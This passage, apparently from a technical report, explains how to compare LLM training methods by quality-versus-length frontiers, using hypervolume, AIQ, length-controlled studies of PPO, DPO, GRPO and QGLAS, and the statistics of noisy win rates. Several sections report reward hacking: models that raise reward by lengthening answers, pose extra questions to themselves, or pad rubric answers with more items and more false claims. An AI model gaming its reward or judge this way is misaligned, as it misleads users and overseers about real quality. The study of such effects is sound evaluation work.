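The hypervolume is another common summary. With two measures it is an area. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a chosen reference point. For quality and length, the reference point is a maximum length, L_ref, and a minimum quality, Q_ref. If the n frontier points run from shortest to longest, the area under the staircase is the sum of n rectangles:

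area = Σ (Lᵢ₊₁ − Lᵢ) × (Qᵢ − Q_ref), with Lₙ₊₁ = L_ref.

If one frontier fully dominates another, it always has the larger area, provided the reference point is worse than every point in both quality and length. Not all other averages guarantee this. When frontiers cross, neither method is better for everyone, but the area still ranks one of them first. Guerreiro and colleagues note that any measure that ranks all sets of points contains a preference about how the points should be spread.

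For A and B, the preference is mostly in the choice of range. Starting at 200 tokens, where both methods have a checkpoint available, B builds up its lead as follows:

| Lengths | A | B | B's lead × number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–230 | 48 | 50 | 2 × 30 = 60 |
| 230–240 | 48 | 55 | 7 × 10 = 70 |
| 240–270 | 52 | 55 | 3 × 30 = 90 |
| 270–300 | 52 | 58 | 6 × 30 = 180 |
| 300–320 | 57 | 58 | 1 × 20 = 20 |
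| 320–360 | 57 | 59 | 2 × 40 = 80 |

Up to 360 tokens, the area under B's staircase is 500 units larger than the area under A's. Beyond that, A's staircase stays at 60% and B's at 59%, so A gains one unit on B with each extra token and draws level at 860. Raising the upper limit from 800 tokens to 900 therefore changes which method has the larger area from B to A. Neither method has a checkpoint longer than 360 tokens, so the ranking depends on lengths nobody tested.

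Other choices that look minor move the switch as well:

| How the area is calculated | Upper limit beyond which A leads |
|---|---|
| Staircases from 200 tokens | 860 |
| Straight lines from 200 tokens | about 719 |
| Staircases from 200 tokens, logarithmic length | about 2,320 |
| Staircases from 190 tokens, minimum quality 48% | 880 |
| Staircases from 190 tokens, minimum quality 0% | 1,360 |

The last two rows follow the standard definition, which starts counting at each method's own shortest checkpoint. B therefore gets credit for the 10 tokens between 190 and 200, where A has no checkpoint. That credit is 20 units if quality is measured from 48% and 500 if it is measured from zero. Multiplying an axis by a constant, such as a fixed tokens-to-words rate, doesn't change the rankings, but a logarithmic length axis does because it compresses the long lengths where A leads.

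Li and Yao give an example in which a smaller change to the reference point reverses which of two sets of points has the larger area. With the reference point at (11, 9), the first set has an area of 44 and the second 40. At (10, 11), the areas are 48 and 49.

A convention at least stops developers from choosing the reference point after they have seen the results. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) places the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst value on each axis, using only the points that no other point dominates. When A's and B's points are pooled, the undominated ones range from 190 to 360 tokens and from 50% to 60%, so the reference point is 377 tokens and 49%. B's area is then 1,300 and A's is 847. A's 200-token checkpoint adds nothing to its area because it scores 48%, which is below the reference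 point's 49%. The rule clearly favours B because the reference point is only 17 tokens beyond the length at which A takes the lead.

Dividing the area by the width of the range gives an average quality, which is easier to read. Hu, Bieker and colleagues call their version AIQ, for average improvement in quality, and calculate it from the hull over a range of costs common to all the systems. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) also uses AIQ, and handles systems that don't span the whole range by extending each system's best quality, unchanged, up to the highest cost. In the example, AIQ from 200 to 360 tokens is 57.1 for B and 54.9 for A. From 200 to 1,000 tokens, it is 58.6 for B and 59.0 for A. Adding one system that uses many more tokens can therefore stretch the common range and reverse the order of two others.

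Area also changes little when a frontier loses most of its options. In the question-answering test that Xie and colleagues analysed, discarding the nine frontier assignments that were not on the hull reduced the area by only 0.00066, with both axes scaled from 0 to 1. One discarded assignment was 0.07 from the nearest one kept. Across all eight of their tests, the points on the hull retained more than 99.9% of the area. Two frontiers with almost equal areas may therefore offer users quite different choices.

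Area is most useful for ranking many methods automatically, as in a large search over training settings. When comparing two methods, readers learn more from the plot and the gap at a few lengths. If a report gives an area, the developer should set the range before seeing the results and base it on the lengths users would accept.

### When one number is enough

There are four common ways to reduce a curve of quality against length, or against any other resource, to a single number for each method. All of them usually lose information, but each fully describes curves of a particular shape.

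| Summary | A | B | Curves for which it loses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality at a fixed length (300 tokens) | 57% | 58% | Flat curves, or curves separated by the same number of points at every length |
| Length needed for a fixed quality (58%) | 360 | 270 | Curves of the same shape, where one method needs a constant multiple of the other's length |
| Quality at the plateau, where more length stops helping | 60%? | 59%? | Curves that level off before the shortest length of interest |
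| Returns to length (points gained per doubling) | 14.2 | 12.0 | Straight lines on a logarithmic length axis that start from the same point |

The first two summaries favour B, and the last two favour A.

When every model has the same token limit, a conventional benchmark score amounts to quality at a fixed length. If the curves are flat, any limit gives the same result. If they rise in parallel, changing the limit changes the scores but not the gap between them. If the gap changes with length, the ranking can depend on the limit.

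Comparing lengths at a fixed quality works well for measuring improvements in efficiency. If a new method needs 20% fewer tokens than the old one at every win rate, that one number describes the whole improvement. The comparison doesn't work at a quality that only the new method can reach, because there is no old length to compare with.

The plateau values have question marks because the data don't establish a plateau for either method. B gained only one point over its last 50 tokens, which may be the start of a plateau. A gained three points over its last 60 tokens and may still be improving. If a curve never levels off, its "plateau" is just the quality at the longest length tested. Even a real plateau value doesn't show how many tokens the method needs to reach it.

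Returns to length are the slope of the curve when length is on a logarithmic scale. A rises from 48% at 200 tokens to 60% at 360, or 14.2 points per doubling, while B gains 12.0 points per doubling between its shortest and longest checkpoints. A's returns are higher partly because it starts from lower quality, and slopes alone are enough to compare straight lines only if the lines share a starting point. Some curves are straight only when quality is also on a logarithmic scale, and their slope is the percentage gain in quality for each 1% increase in length.

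Another option is to subtract a penalty for each token from the quality score and compare each method's best penalized score, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

### Four patterns to recognise

Most plots of two frontiers show one of four patterns, or a combination of them.

Between 200 and 320 tokens, B's curve is higher than A's at every length, so B is an upward shift from A. This holds however much a user minds long answers, which makes an upward shift the strongest evidence that a method improves the answers themselves, provided the judge treats both methods' style and formatting alike.

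Between its last two checkpoints, A moved along one frontier, from a 57% win rate with 300 tokens to 60% with 360. Reporting that further training raised the win rate by three points would be accurate, but a user who could already get 60% by asking the earlier checkpoint for more detail would have gained nothing. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* describes a similar trade, in which methods that aim mainly for accuracy became more accurate but used tools much less efficiently.

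A single change can both move along a frontier and shift it upward. Suppose a developer replaces A's 300-token checkpoint with B's 320-token one, and the win rate rises from 57% to 59%. A's straight-line frontier reaches 58% at 320 tokens, so one percentage point of the gain is movement along that frontier and the other is an upward shift. This calculation needs a result from the old method at the new length. If the new method's answers are all longer than any the old method produced, the developer cannot separate the two effects without first getting longer answers from the old method, by prompting it or changing its training settings.

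When two frontiers cross, the better method depends on the length, so it is useful to report where they cross and how large the gap is on each side. B suits readers who want fewer than 360 tokens on average, and A suits those who will accept 360 or more for one extra point. Someone who would never accept answers that long can treat B's frontier as an upward shift of A's.

On a flat curve, extra length does not improve quality, so one score is enough. GPT-5 came close to this on simple mathematics problems, where more reasoning effort did not raise its accuracy. A perfectly flat curve has a frontier of one point, because the shortest setting dominates every longer one. The developer can report that setting's quality and length, and the range of lengths over which the score stayed flat.

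## What frontiers have shown about preference training

Comparisons at equal length show that how much preference training improves answers, rather than just lengthening them, depends on the training data, the reward and the settings. In experiments from 2023, reinforcement learning raised rewards largely by making answers longer. Several later methods have improved quality at a given length, or kept quality steady while cutting length by about a third.

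### How much of a reward gain comes from length

On each of three datasets, Singhal and colleagues compared a supervised model with the same model after PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to web questions, Stack contains technical answers with upvotes from a question-and-answer site, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse replies.

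To separate out the effect of length, they sorted both models' answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. For each bucket b they calculated ΔR_b, the trained model's average reward minus the supervised model's. They then averaged these differences, weighting each by n_b, the number of answers in the bucket:

non-length reward gain = Σ n_b ΔR_b / Σ n_b.

Suppose a supervised model writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average of 1, so its overall average is 0.2. After training, it writes 20 short answers averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1, so its overall average is 0.9. The overall average rose by 0.7, but short and long answers each improved by only 0.1. About 14% of the improvement would have remained if the model had not shifted to longer answers.

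| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length reward gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

By this measure, almost all of the gain in the WebGPT run was movement along a frontier, while about half of the gain on Stack was an upward shift. Reporting only total reward would have made all three runs look similarly successful.

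The 2% is imprecise because a bucket is informative only if it contains answers from both models, and on WebGPT and Stack the two models' answers hardly overlapped in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a drift penalty three times as strong, which kept the WebGPT answers much closer to their original length. The non-length share was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. Stack's share may be high partly because the supervised model's answers there were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow. Answers in the same bucket may also respond to different prompts, so the method doesn't fully control for question difficulty.

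### Training on length alone

The reward model is a poor measure of quality here, since it is the thing that training exploits. Singhal and colleagues also had simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compare each trained model with the supervised one on 500 prompts per dataset. For one of these comparisons they replaced the learned reward with

1 − |length / target − 1|,

which is highest when an answer has exactly the target length (156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD). For another they did no training at all. They sampled eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest.

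Each cell below gives the mean length in tokens, then the win rate against the supervised model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 100; 50% | 203; 50% | 59; 50% |
| Longest of eight answers | 141; 48% | 249; 57% | 117; 52% |
| Length reward, no drift penalty | 167; 53% | 248; 58% | 163; 51% |
| Length reward | 118; 56% | 252; 59% | 98; 64% |
| Learned reward | 230; 58% | 257; 58% | 94; 63% |

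The length reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. That is a poor result for the learned reward, but it doesn't mean that the annotators simply preferred longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the model trained on length gave shorter and better answers than the longest-of-eight method, so training on length alone must have changed more than the length of the answers.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty was responsible. Repetitive padding is improbable under the supervised model, so a model that has to write more without drifting far from it may learn to write more descriptively instead. The runs without a drift penalty fit this explanation, since their answers on WebGPT and RLCD were much longer and won less often.

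Stack is the clearest case of movement along a frontier. Choosing the supervised model's longest answers gave a 57% win rate at 249 tokens, nearly the same as the 58% at 257 tokens from PPO with the learned reward. A developer who saw only the 58% might conclude that training had taught the model to write better answers.

This seems to contradict the reward analysis, in which Stack had the largest non-length share and WebGPT the smallest, but the two analyses measure quality differently. On WebGPT, the reward model scored longer answers higher, but the annotators did not prefer the supervised model's longest answers. The share of a gain that comes from length therefore depends on the quality measure, so a report should give the measure along with the share.

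Changing the training settings produced more operating points on WebGPT. The win rates below are against standard PPO, so they are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Training | Mean length (tokens) | Win rate against standard PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 100 | 42 |
| PPO with a stronger drift penalty | 120 | 45 |
| PPO that ignores very long answers | 127 | 48 |
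| PPO with rescaled rewards | 128 | 49 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 50 |

Rescaling means subtracting a running average from each reward and dividing by a running measure of spread. It shortened the average answer by 102 tokens and lowered quality by one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The frontier is nearly flat between 128 and 230 tokens, so most users would do better with the shorter answers. However, rescaling did significantly worse than standard PPO on Stack (46%) and RLCD (41%).

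Singhal and colleagues traced most of the problem to the reward models. On WebGPT, the standard reward model matched people's choices 61.5% of the time, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. When they balanced the training pairs by length, the correlation fell to −0.13, but agreement with people's choices also fell, to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The standard model had apparently learned little about people's preferences except that they favoured longer answers. Adding random preferred answers as extra negative examples worked better, with 62.5% agreement and a correlation of 0.35.

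### Comparing reinforcement-learning methods by their frontiers

*ODIN* compared training methods mainly by their frontiers. It also tried to remove the influence of length from the reward model without discarding what the model had learned about content.

An ordinary reward model turns its internal description of an answer into one score. *ODIN*'s has two outputs, or heads: r_Q for quality and r_L for length. Their sum has to predict which answer people preferred, under the same Bradley–Terry model that ordinary reward models use. A second term in the training objective separates the heads:

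length loss = |correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length.

Training minimises this loss, which reaches its lowest possible value of −1 when r_Q is uncorrelated with length and r_L is perfectly correlated with it. A third term discourages the heads from relying on the same internal features. After training the reward model, the developer discards r_L and trains the language model on r_Q alone.

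The team trained the reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. A rank correlation between reward and length, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for the quality head. The quality head agreed with people's choices only slightly less often, 69.2% of the time compared with 70.1%.

The correction was less complete than the correlation suggests. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The quality head agreed with them on 82.4% of those pairs, but on only 45.4% of the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. It therefore picked the longer answer in about

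0.66 × 82.4% + 0.34 × 54.6% ≈ 73%

of all pairs. The same calculation gives about 78% for the ordinary reward model. The quality head still favoured longer answers more often than people did, probably because a correlation across answers to many prompts can be near zero while a preference remains between two answers to the same prompt.

To test whether the new reward produced better language models, the team trained Vicuna-7B with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each checkpoint answered 300 open-ended prompts. GPT-4 compared each answer with the starting model's twice, once in each order, and the answer won if GPT-4 preferred it both times or preferred it once and called a tie once. The team plotted the win score against mean answer length. GPT-4's instructions listed level of detail among the qualities to rate, which probably encouraged it to prefer longer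 answers, so the comparison at equal length is especially useful.

The PPO grid had 324 combinations of learning rate, drift penalty, reward cap, clipping threshold and batch size, though the team did not finish those with the weakest drift penalty. ReMax has fewer settings. Most of its early runs produced answers longer than 225 tokens, so the team added runs with closely spaced drift penalties to fill in the shorter lengths. Without these runs, a gap in the ReMax frontier could have looked like a weakness of the method.

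Plots of the runs showed that a stronger drift penalty mostly moved models along the frontier. Other settings had different effects:

- Stricter clipping, which limits how far PPO can change the model in one step, raised the frontier by about 2.5 points of win score, or 1.25 points of win rate. The benefit became erratic when the team also capped the reward.
- Reusing more answers from earlier versions of the model made answers longer without improving the scores near the starting model's length.
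- Subtracting a penalty for length from the reward raised the frontier, but by less than the two-headed reward model did.

With both algorithms, the two-headed reward model's frontier is higher than the ordinary reward model's from about 210 tokens up, which covers most of the plot, even though the ordinary model was given a larger search. A table of each method's best score could not have shown this, because those scores would also have depended on the length of each method's best answers.

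The team then checked GPT-4's verdicts with eight college students, who compared models with similar mean lengths on 60 prompts per comparison. At each of the three lengths tested, the students preferred the models trained with the two-headed reward, by a larger margin when answers were longer. The students' guidelines included brevity, but this alone is unlikely to explain the preference, since both models wrote about the same amount on average. The models scored almost the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as before training (about 49.8%), so the training improved how they answered without adding to their general knowledge.

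*ODIN* remains good evidence that a better reward model can raise a frontier, but it covers one small model and mainly one judge. Its frontiers have no error bars, and each consists of the best of many noisy scores.

### Length in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, and its training pairs often contain only a slight preference for length. In the dialogue data that Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In their summarisation data, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet the models they trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

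The lengthening seems to come from the models extrapolating a slight preference for length far beyond the range in which people had expressed one. A DPO-trained model implies a reward for any answer, based on how much more probable the answer has become since training began. This implied reward had little or no correlation with length among the original training answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation among the trained models' own, longer answers.

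Park and colleagues corrected for this by changing the quantity that DPO tries to increase for each pair:

β × (change in log-probability of the preferred answer − change for the rejected answer) + α × (length of the preferred answer − length of the rejected answer).

Setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO. When α is positive, a longer preferred answer gets part of its score from the second term, so the pair affects the model less. Pairs with a shorter preferred answer affect it more.

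The team trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with several values of α and β. They plotted each version's mean answer length against its win rate, with 90% confidence intervals. GPT-4 judged the answers against the preferred answers in the data. At a given β, the correction made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summarisation, but neither change was statistically significant.

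A table of win rates would therefore have hidden the correction's benefit, which appears when models are compared at equal length. Ordinary DPO can also produce short answers if β is high, because a high β keeps the model close to its starting point. Corrected models with a lower β wrote answers of the same length, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summarisation, both statistically significant differences. Unlike the correction, which limited mainly the length, a high β kept answers short by limiting everything the model learned.

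In the dialogue runs, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers in the first tenth of the first pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. Further training made answers longer but not better, so the early checkpoint dominates the later ones. The corrected run kept length almost steady while its win rate rose throughout. By the end, its answers were almost half as long as ordinary DPO's and won more often.

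Developers had already noticed that DPO stops improving early. Park and colleagues suggest this happens because DPO quickly gains what it can from the judge's length bias and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. The curves fit that explanation, but they come from one small model and one dataset.

A later attempt to shorten DPO's answers had much less effect. Tsymboi and colleagues, citing Park and colleagues, changed their DPO data to favour shorter preferred answers, but the average answer on the public Russian test mentioned earlier fell only from 2,064 tokens to 2,010. The effect may have been smaller because they rebalanced the data instead of adding a length term to the objective. Their model was also larger and newer.

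DPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning on that test can't be divided between better answers and longer ones, because there are no results from the supervised model at about 2,000 tokens. The results on prompts from the company's own staff and applications are easier to interpret:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mean length (tokens) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 221 | 52.23 |
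| Supervised fine-tuning | 308 | 54.81 |
| DPO | 384 | 57.44 |
| DPO with data favouring shorter answers | 375 | 57.05 |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 362 | 59.09 |
| GRPO with a length penalty and a stronger drift penalty | 320 | 58.31 |

Both GRPO versions dominate both DPO versions. The model in the last row scores 3.5 points higher than supervised fine-tuning with only 12 more tokens, so nearly all of that gain is an upward shift.

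### Cutting length without lowering quality

When Tsymboi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on the reward model's score alone, it learned to pose extra questions to itself and answer them. The reward kept rising as the answers grew, but the training was ineffective. Their length penalty compares each answer's length with that of a larger model's answer to the same prompt, so a prompt that needs a long answer can still get one.

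The recipe also worked on the larger Qwen3-32B. On the public test, GRPO raised the win rate from 92.45% to 95.26% and shortened answers from 1,332 tokens to 1,261. Tsymboi and colleagues then tried a reward model trained partly on preferences from inside the company. On the company's prompts, using it instead of the general reward model lengthened answers from an average of 286 tokens to 362 and lowered the score from 70.73% to 68.58%. They suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of style from the internal preferences.

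Length penalties can interfere with what a model learns about quality. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in group-based methods such as GRPO. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four answers have quality rewards of 0.50, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.68. The average is 0.60, so training should encourage the third answer. If the worst answer is also the shortest and gets a bonus of 0.12 for brevity, the average rises to 0.63. Training now discourages the third answer, although neither its quality nor its length has changed.

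Weng and colleagues' method, QGLAS, prevents such reversals. It first uses quality alone to decide which answers are above average. It then averages the lengths of those answers and gives extra encouragement to the ones shorter than that average. The extra encouragement is larger when the good answers are close in quality and smaller when one is clearly better. Because only above-average answers can receive it, training never encourages a bad answer for being short.

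The team trained Qwen3-4B on 13,000 open-ended prompts and tested it on instruction following, difficult user requests and creative writing. They varied the strength of QGLAS and of two existing methods, GR³ and GRLC, which both add length to the reward before comparing answers. The table gives averages over the three tests. Lengths include the model's reasoning and final answer.

| Training | Mean length (tokens) | Average score |
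|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 3,792 | 20.46 |
| Reinforcement learning for quality only | 4,207 | 32.04 |
| QGLAS, weakest setting | 3,629 | 33.35 |
| QGLAS, second-weakest setting | 3,134 | 33.24 |
| QGLAS, main setting | 2,845 | 32.28 |
| QGLAS, strongest setting | 2,274 | 29.04 |
| GR³ at a similar length to the main setting | 2,824 | 29.20 |
| GRLC at a similar length to the main setting | 2,877 | 29.14 |

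The three weaker settings of QGLAS all dominate training for quality only. At the main setting, QGLAS and quality-only training have nearly equal average scores, which a leaderboard would have shown as a tie, but QGLAS uses 32% fewer tokens. QGLAS also dominates every GR³ and GRLC setting except the shortest one for each, which produced answers shorter than any from QGLAS, so the frontier shifts upward over almost the whole range.

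This evidence is stronger than *ODIN*'s because Weng and colleagues trained the main setting of QGLAS and its closest rivals three times each, with different random seeds. QGLAS beat GR³ by 2.0 to 4.1 points and GRLC by 2.1 to 4.2 points, while each method's scores typically varied by about half a point between seeds. QGLAS's 0.24-point lead over training for quality only is within that variation, so the safe conclusion is that QGLAS saved tokens without measurably lowering the average score. On GLM-4.7-Flash, a larger model that the team trained only once per method, QGLAS scored 60.03 with 4,904 tokens, and training for quality only scored 60.30 with 7,199 tokens.

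Preventing reversals accounted for only part of the improvement. GR³ reversed the direction of training for about 5% of answers when a reward model supplied the scores, and for 19% when a judge with a rubric did. When Weng and colleagues corrected these reversals, GR³ kept 80% to 87% of the gain from training for quality only, up from 75.5%. QGLAS kept the whole gain, but only 82% of it when the bonus strength was fixed, so adapting the bonus to each group of answers also helped.

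The average scores don't show that instruction following got worse. On the instruction-following test, which uses programs to check whether answers obey precise requirements, the original Qwen3-4B scored 29.22 with 2,548 tokens. After training for quality only, it scored 26.89 with 2,834, so the original model dominates the trained one. GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 53.00 to 40.11 on the same test. QGLAS neither caused nor repaired this loss. Most of the rise in Qwen3-4B's average came from creative writing, which rose from 16.53 to 48.20. When the team replaced the reward model with judges that scored answers directly or against a rubric, Qwen3-4B's instruction-following score rose to about 33. The choice of reward determined which abilities improved, and a separate frontier for each test would show this, while a frontier for the average does not.

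The lengths include reasoning, so some or all of the reduction may be in text that users never read. Shorter reasoning lowers the cost of running the model just as shorter answers do, but the results don't establish that the final answers became more concise.

### Longer answers that meet more criteria

Rubrics are a common alternative to reward models. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, a judge decides which ones an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Training on rubrics can make answers much longer, even though specific criteria might seem harder to exploit than a general impression of quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rubrics in medicine and science. They used either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to check the criteria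 during training. Three leading models then rated answers from before and after training on a scale from 1 to 7, without seeing the rubrics.

| Subject | Judge used in training | Length after training, relative to before | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
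| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

The more accurate judge reduced both the growth in length and the loss of quality, but in all four runs the answers still became longer and their overall rating fell. With that rating on the vertical axis, the original model dominates the trained one in every run.

The rubric results alone, by contrast, would have suggested a large improvement. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the same three leading models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, also rose from about 0.23 to 0.32.

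Separate ratings help explain the disagreement. The medical model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should include, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. A longer answer has more chances to include items that earn points, and the penalty for a false or irrelevant addition is small. Mahmoud and colleagues found that incorrect claims increased as answers grew longer, although they note that this correlation does not prove the mechanism.

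The judges without rubrics were told to rate conciseness among other qualities, and to put a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. This bias toward shorter answers probably lowered the trained model's overall ratings, but it doesn't account for the additional false claims. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact sizes of the losses are uncertain.

Plotting the rubric score against length would have shown that answers grew longer but not that they became less accurate. The trained model would have appeared to give better but longer answers, which some users would accept. Comparing the two models at equal length, by asking the trained model for shorter answers or the original for longer ones, would help separate the errors that come with writing more from those that training introduced.

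## Estimating a frontier from noisy checkpoints

The A and B example treated every win rate as exact. Real win rates are estimates from a few hundred prompts. A frontier keeps whichever checkpoints scored highest, so it tends to favor those whose estimates came out high by chance. A measured frontier is therefore too high on average, and the error grows with the number of checkpoints a developer tries.

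### Where the noise comes from

Five things can change a score without any change in the training method.

| Source | What would differ on another attempt | Do more prompts reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Another sample of prompts might be easier or harder | Yes |
| Decoding | The model would write different answers | Yes |
| Judge | The judge would reverse some close verdicts | Yes, but not a consistent bias |
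| Training seed | The same configuration would produce a different model | No |
| Neighbouring checkpoints | A model saved slightly earlier or later would score differently | Partly |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the effect of the prompts data noise and the effect of random decoding prediction noise. If D and P are the two variances for a single prompt, and the model answers each of N prompts K times, the variance of the average score is

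(D + P/K) / N.

Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the prediction noise, while adding prompts reduces both kinds of noise. If the developer can get new prompts, it is therefore better to spread a fixed number of answers over more prompts than to sample each prompt more often.

Repeating a test on the same prompts measures only part of the noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, re-scored fixed checkpoints with three decoding seeds, which control the random choices in sampling. One checkpoint scored 44.6%, 46.5% and 44.2% on 30 competition problems, although each score averaged 32 attempts per problem. A different set of 30 problems could have moved the score much further, since the choice of problems alone could give a standard error of up to 9 points.

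Training noise is a separate source of variation. A new training seed changes the order of the data and the starting values of any added parameters, which can make the model better or worse on many prompts at once. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores varied between training runs of the same recipe by roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points on its 1,000-item test. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports a variation of only 0.3 points over three runs, and scores in the QGLAS experiments varied by about half a point. Developers therefore have to measure training noise for their own setup.

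*Signal and Noise* (2025) describes measuring the variation between runs by averaging the scores of each run's last few checkpoints, to smooth out the movement between them, and then taking the standard deviation of these averages across runs. Repeating large runs is often too expensive, so the paper proposes using the spread among the final checkpoints of a single run instead. That spread doesn't capture anything that makes a whole run better or worse.

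### Standard errors of win rates

Suppose a checkpoint wins each prompt with probability p and there are no ties. One result, 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has variance p(1 − p)/n. In percentage points,

standard error of a win rate = 100 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Near a 50% win rate, the standard error is 2.9 points for 300 prompts and 1.8 for AlpacaEval's 805. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a measured win rate of 55% on 300 prompts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 61%. Ties reduce the error a little, to 2.4 points for 300 prompts if 30% of them end in ties.

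*ODIN*'s win score counts each win as +100 and each loss as −100. If w and l are the shares of wins and losses,

standard error of a win score = 100 × √((w + l − (w − l)²)/n).

With 300 prompts this can reach 5.8 points, more than twice the 2.5-point gain that *ODIN* reports from stricter clipping. That gain has more support than a difference between two single scores would, because it compares frontiers that are each made from many runs, but it is still small enough to need an error bar.

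The error in a difference between two checkpoints depends on whether they answered the same prompts:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

With separate prompts the covariance is zero. With shared prompts it is usually positive, because a prompt that is easy for one checkpoint tends to be easy for the other. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the variance of the difference is usually close to the variance of a single model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Those tests all had right and wrong answers, so the correlation may differ for judged win rates. If it is 0.5, these are the smallest gaps that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

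| Prompts | Standard error of one win rate | Gap needed, separate prompts | Gap needed, shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| 805 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

With 805 shared prompts, B's largest leads over A, of 6 and 7 points, would be significant, but its 3-point lead at 240 tokens would not. A's one-point lead at 360 tokens would be significant only with about 9,600 shared prompts.

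Sampling several answers to each prompt helps most when the models being compared answer the same prompts, because sharing prompts already removes much of the data noise. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical comparison can detect differences of 11 points with neither technique, 8 points with shared problems, and 2 to 4 points with shared problems and many answers to each.

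### Why the best points are too high

Suppose ten checkpoints have the same true win rate and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true win rate. With 20 checkpoints, the excess is 1.87 standard errors.

Shared prompts shrink this excess. If the scores have correlation ρ, each error consists of a part common to all the checkpoints and a part of its own. The common part raises or lowers every score equally and is zero on average, so it doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. Only the separate parts inflate the maximum, and their standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

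expected excess = c × standard error × √(1 − ρ),

where c is 1.54 for ten checkpoints. The table gives the excess in percentage points, with ρ = 0.5 for shared prompts.

| Equally good checkpoints | c | 300 separate prompts each | 300 shared prompts | 805 shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
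| 100 | 2.51 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 3.1 |

On a staircase frontier, the bias also grows with length. The value at 200 tokens is the best score among the few checkpoints that short, while the value at 400 tokens is the best among all of them. If ten checkpoints of different lengths all have a true win rate of 55%, the true frontier is flat. But if the checkpoints were measured on 300 shared prompts, the staircase would rise on average from 55% at the shortest length to 58.1% at the longest. A reader would wrongly conclude that longer answers raise the win rate by about three points.

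Noise also puts the wrong checkpoints on the frontier. A's 280-token checkpoint was one point worse than its 240-token one, but with 300 shared prompts it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of scoring higher and looking like a useful option. *Learning the Pareto Front Using Bootstrapped Observation Samples* (Kim, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2023) proves that the number of measurements needed to identify a frontier grows with the inverse square of such margins, so halving a margin means about four times as many measurements.

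This bias can create a false gap between methods when one has more checkpoints to choose from. If two methods are equally good but one has 100 checkpoints and the other has 10, the first will appear about 2 points better at the longest lengths when all are scored on the same 300 prompts.

### Reporting the best of many scores

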